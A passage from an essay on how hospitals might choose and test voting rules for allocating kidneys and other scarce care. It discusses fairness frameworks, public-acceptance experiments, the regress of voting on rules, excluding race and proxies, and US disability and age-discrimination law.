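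*Accountability for reasonableness and criteria for admission, triage and discharge*, an analysis of recommendations for intensive care, explains that the framework focuses on process because people may be unable to agree on principles. But a hospital could meet all four conditions with either Borda or ranked pairs, since it could publish respectable reasons for each. *Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions*, a study of a Ugandan hospital, notes that appealing to fair-minded people narrows the controversy without eliminating it.

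People also disagree about what makes a procedure fair. Charlton and DiStefano report that some critics find the relevance condition too vague, and others object that it excludes religious reasons. They add that procedure alone can justify the result of a coin toss, because neither heads nor tails is better, whereas some ways of allocating healthcare are morally better than others.

Charlton and DiStefano therefore propose an additional test of whether an institution's principles, methods and individual decisions fit together. For example, a hospital might announce that it ignores past drinking but repeatedly rank former drinkers below patients who are otherwise alike. A lasting conflict like this would be a warning sign. Passing the test would not be enough to justify the hospital's decisions, since an institution can be consistent and still act immorally.

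### Which compromises people accept

Public acceptance is easier to measure. The health experiments by Moore and colleagues included cases where adding and multiplying benefits pointed to different compromises. Among participants who saw only numbers, 54% of answers favored the proposal with the higher product and 17% the one with the higher sum. Among those who also saw charts, 67–76% favored the higher product. Participants preferred it even when the only chart they saw made the higher sum look larger.

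Participants seem to have needed the charts. When one proposal was best by both methods, participants without charts chose it only 42% of the time, not far above the 33% expected from guessing. Those with charts chose it 64–76% of the time. A hospital that asks the public to compare rules using tables of numbers may learn little about what people value.

The result also depends on which rules people compare. Moore and colleagues' participants preferred multiplication to a rule based only on the worst-off group's result, which suggests that they wanted some equality but not above all else. Moore and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Bruner and by Frohlich and colleagues in which people preferred the largest total to the best result for the worst-off. Someone who knew only those earlier experiments might conclude that the public wants hospitals to add up benefits, which is the opposite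 of what the new experiment alone might suggest.

Moore and colleagues gave the same task to LLMs, with written instructions for the calculations in place of charts. GPT-4 favored the higher product more often than people did. But when one proposal was best by both methods and the benefits took only the values 1, 51 and 101, GPT-4 chose it no more often than chance. It did better when the prompt explained how to multiply or when the benefits varied more widely. Claude 3 performed similarly, and smaller LLMs were closer to chance. GPT-4's agreement with people in the disputed cases is therefore weak evidence that it would make the same compromises elsewhere. These LLMs are several generations old, and newer ones may do much better at the arithmetic.

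A more basic problem with choosing a rule because people accept it is that they may accept an unjust one. Charlton and DiStefano observe that a racist society might support allocating care by race, but that this support would not make the allocation right.

### Voting on the voting rule

If a hospital lets people vote on which rule to use, that vote needs a rule too. The choice of that rule could change the result, as it does in the earlier example of 100 people and three patients, where counting first places selects A, elimination with a runoff selects C, and the Borda count selects B.

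Suppose everyone knows this and ranks the three rules by the patients they would select. If the hospital counts first places to choose a rule, counting first places wins with 40 votes. If it uses elimination with a runoff, that rule wins by 60 to 40, and if it uses Borda, Borda wins. Each rule wins when the hospital uses it to choose, so the vote on rules only repeats the original disagreement. Adding another vote on how to choose the rule would not help.

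In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) want even questions like stakeholder weights to be decided democratically, for instance by a deliberative council with expert advisers. They also want an earlier decision about whether to build the AI system at all. A council could discover objections that a survey would miss, but someone has to choose its members and decide whether a simple majority is enough. Bachmann and colleagues leave most such institutional questions to others.

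In practice, a hospital board with the legal power to choose a rule can stop the regress by adopting one without first voting on how to vote. But this reply is weak when the people with authority are also the people whose exclusive power is in dispute, as were the men who could extend the vote to women. A board of only clinicians would be in a similar position when deciding how much weight patients should have. Its authority is more defensible if the people it left out can appeal and the rule expires after a few years unless the board renews it.

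Broad agreement about the rule can also stop the regress if every reasonable way of counting leads to the same choice. The food charity came close because almost any method of combining the participants' proposals would have given the staff the largest share of the votes. But the exact share depended on averaging the proposals. Similarly, a hospital where people agree that patients should have a say would still have to choose between giving them 20% and 40% of the votes.

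A third reply is to choose the rule before anyone knows which patients will gain, which would stop people from supporting whichever rule favored their preferred patient. The philosopher John Rawls extended this idea by imagining people who choose principles without knowing their own place in society. Harsanyi used a similar thought experiment but, as Moore and colleagues point out, reached different conclusions.

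Suppose three kinds of patient are equally common, and a hospital must choose between two policies. The first gives them survival chances of 80%, 60% and 20%, and the second gives them 50%, 45% and 40%. Harsanyi's chooser would pick the first policy because its average is higher, 53% against 45%. Rawls's chooser would pick the second because its worst-off patients have a 40% chance instead of 20%. Not knowing who will gain keeps the choosers from favoring themselves, but they still need a view about risk and equality.

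Real people also know a lot about themselves. A dialysis patient, for example, knows that a high weight on waiting time will help her. A hospital can still use a weaker version of the idea by asking people to choose a rule before showing them any results for named patients, transplant centers or neighborhoods.

### Limits outside the vote

A vote should not settle everything. Baum and Slavkovik separate deciding which options are permissible from choosing among them, and a hospital can apply its limits in the first step. They also suggest that some people, such as doctors or stakeholder representatives, might have the power to block a decision because of their role.

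Patients need such a power over some matters. For example, the patient decides whether to accept a kidney from an older donor, even if everyone else would decide differently. But individual rights can conflict with other conditions on a rule. Baum and Slavkovik cite Amartya Sen's theorem that no rule can accept every set of preferences, let at least two people each decide some matter for themselves, and always respect unanimous preferences.

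Who gets the organ can depend on when staff apply a limit. In the example with 23 voters, the runoff gives the order A, B, C. Suppose B is medically unsuitable. If the staff cross B off the finished list, A gets the kidney, but if they remove B before the vote, C beats A by 15 to 8. Removing ineligible patients first is usually better, because the result then reflects people's views of the patients who can receive the organ.

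Some limits exclude features that should not affect priority, such as race, religion and wealth. The vast majority of respondents in Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's preliminary surveys ruled these out. This agreement makes the exclusions easier to defend, but a hospital should not make them depend on it. Otherwise a later survey, or a successful campaign to change people's values, could bring race back into the formula.

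A hospital can exclude a feature in three ways, with different effects. It can remove the feature from the formula, remove proxies (other features that carry the same information), or forbid a particular outcome. Suppose two racial groups each have 100 patients with equal medical need, and the hospital has 40 kidneys. Sixty patients in the first group and 20 in the second live near the hospital.

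| Limit | How the hospital chooses patients | Kidneys to first group | Kidneys to second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | First group goes first | 40 | 0 |
| Remove race | Lottery among patients who live nearby | 30 on average | 10 on average |
| Remove race and distance | Lottery among all patients | 20 on average | 20 on average |
| Forbid a large gap | Patients who live nearby, with at least 18 kidneys for each group | At most 22 | At least 18 |

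Removing race from the formula still leaves a gap of 20 kidneys in this example. US kidney allocation had a similar problem when a race-based equation delayed when Black patients began to accrue waiting time. A formula that used waiting time but not race would have preserved that delay. To correct it, transplant programs had to know which patients were Black.

Some proxies also carry medical information, which is lost if they are removed. A long journey can damage some organs, so distance may deserve some weight. A surgeon needs to know whether a patient will accept a blood transfusion, but the answer can reveal the patient's religion, since Jehovah's Witnesses commonly refuse transfusions. Proxies may also be hard to find when the model is flexible, because it can combine several harmless-looking features to infer something that none of them reveals alone.

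Forbidding an outcome catches such combinations, but it requires the hospital to record the feature it wants to ignore. It can also mean passing over an individual because of race, which may be illegal. It is safer to respond to a large gap by redesigning the formula than by moving particular patients up or down the list.

### Age and disability

Age and disability are harder to exclude than race because they can affect how much a patient would benefit. In the United States, Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 forbids disability discrimination in programs that receive federal money, which includes most hospitals. A more detailed rule, issued by the Department of Health and Human Services in 2024, forbids hospitals from limiting treatment because of stereotypes about a disability, a judgment that the patient will burden others, or a belief that a disabled person's life is worth less.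 A group of states challenged the rule in court the same year, so a hospital should check its current status before relying on the details.

The Age Discrimination Act of 1975 covers the same kinds of programs but has broader exceptions. A program may take age into account when doing so is necessary for its normal operation or for an objective set by statute. The National Organ Transplant Act requires the transplant network to address children's particular needs, which supports giving lung candidates points for being under 18. That provision gives much less support to the kidney survey's preference for a 30-year-old over a 70-year-old.

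Even if a formula leaves out age and disability, other factors can act as proxies for them. A weight on survival after transplant, for example, will tend to lower the scores of older patients and of people whose disabilities shorten their lives. Ten-year survival usually separates older from younger patients more than one-year survival does. A forecast for a particular patient is easier to defend than an assumption about everyone with the same diagnosis. A hospital can't justify an unlawful formula by showing that most survey respondents preferred it.

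### Comparing rules before adoption

Before adopting a rule, a hospital can run several rules on the same profile and look for cases where they disagree. It should choose the rules and test cases first, so nobody can drop a rule after seeing an unwelcome result. Some cases can come from past records, with details changed to protect patients, and others can test rare situations such as cycles and near-ties.

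The number of disagreements will depend heavily on the cases. Moore and colleagues compared adding and multiplying on three existing datasets. The two methods disagreed in 0.7% of cases from Moral Machine and 1.0% from NLPositionality. For the third, Value Kaleidoscope, they report 15%, but their counts of 1,521 disagreements in 98,694 cases give only 1.5%. A hospital with 500 decisions a year would have about five disagreements at 1% and 75 at 15%. A committee could discuss five cases at length, but probably not 75.

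Staff should also check whether each disagreement between the rules would remain after a small change in the profile. In the example with 23 voters, suppose one person who ranks the patients A, B, C switches to B, A, C. Patient B then wins under both ranked pairs and the runoff, and ties with C under Borda. If the rankings are predictions, a single error could have caused most of the disagreement. In that case, staff should first ask the 23 people for their actual rankings.

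The hospital can then publish the cases on which the rules still disagree, with each rule's choice and a plain explanation of it. Patients, staff and members of the public could comment on these cases before the board chooses a rule. Reviewers should see the patients' circumstances before they learn which patient each rule favors, or they may defend the rule they already like.

After adoption, the system can flag new cases in which the rules disagree and send them to the ethics committee. A surgeon with a few minutes to place a kidney can't wait for a meeting, so the hospital also needs a default rule for urgent cases. The committee can review those decisions later and recommend changes. The committee needs its own voting rule, so the question of how to choose a rule comes up again, but only for cases where the choice affects the outcome.

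A result can be unacceptable even when all the rules agree on it. If most of the individual models penalize patients from poor neighborhoods, every rule may rank those patients low, and the system will flag nothing. The staff should also review a random sample of the cases in which all the rules agree, and compare how different groups of patients fare across the whole list.
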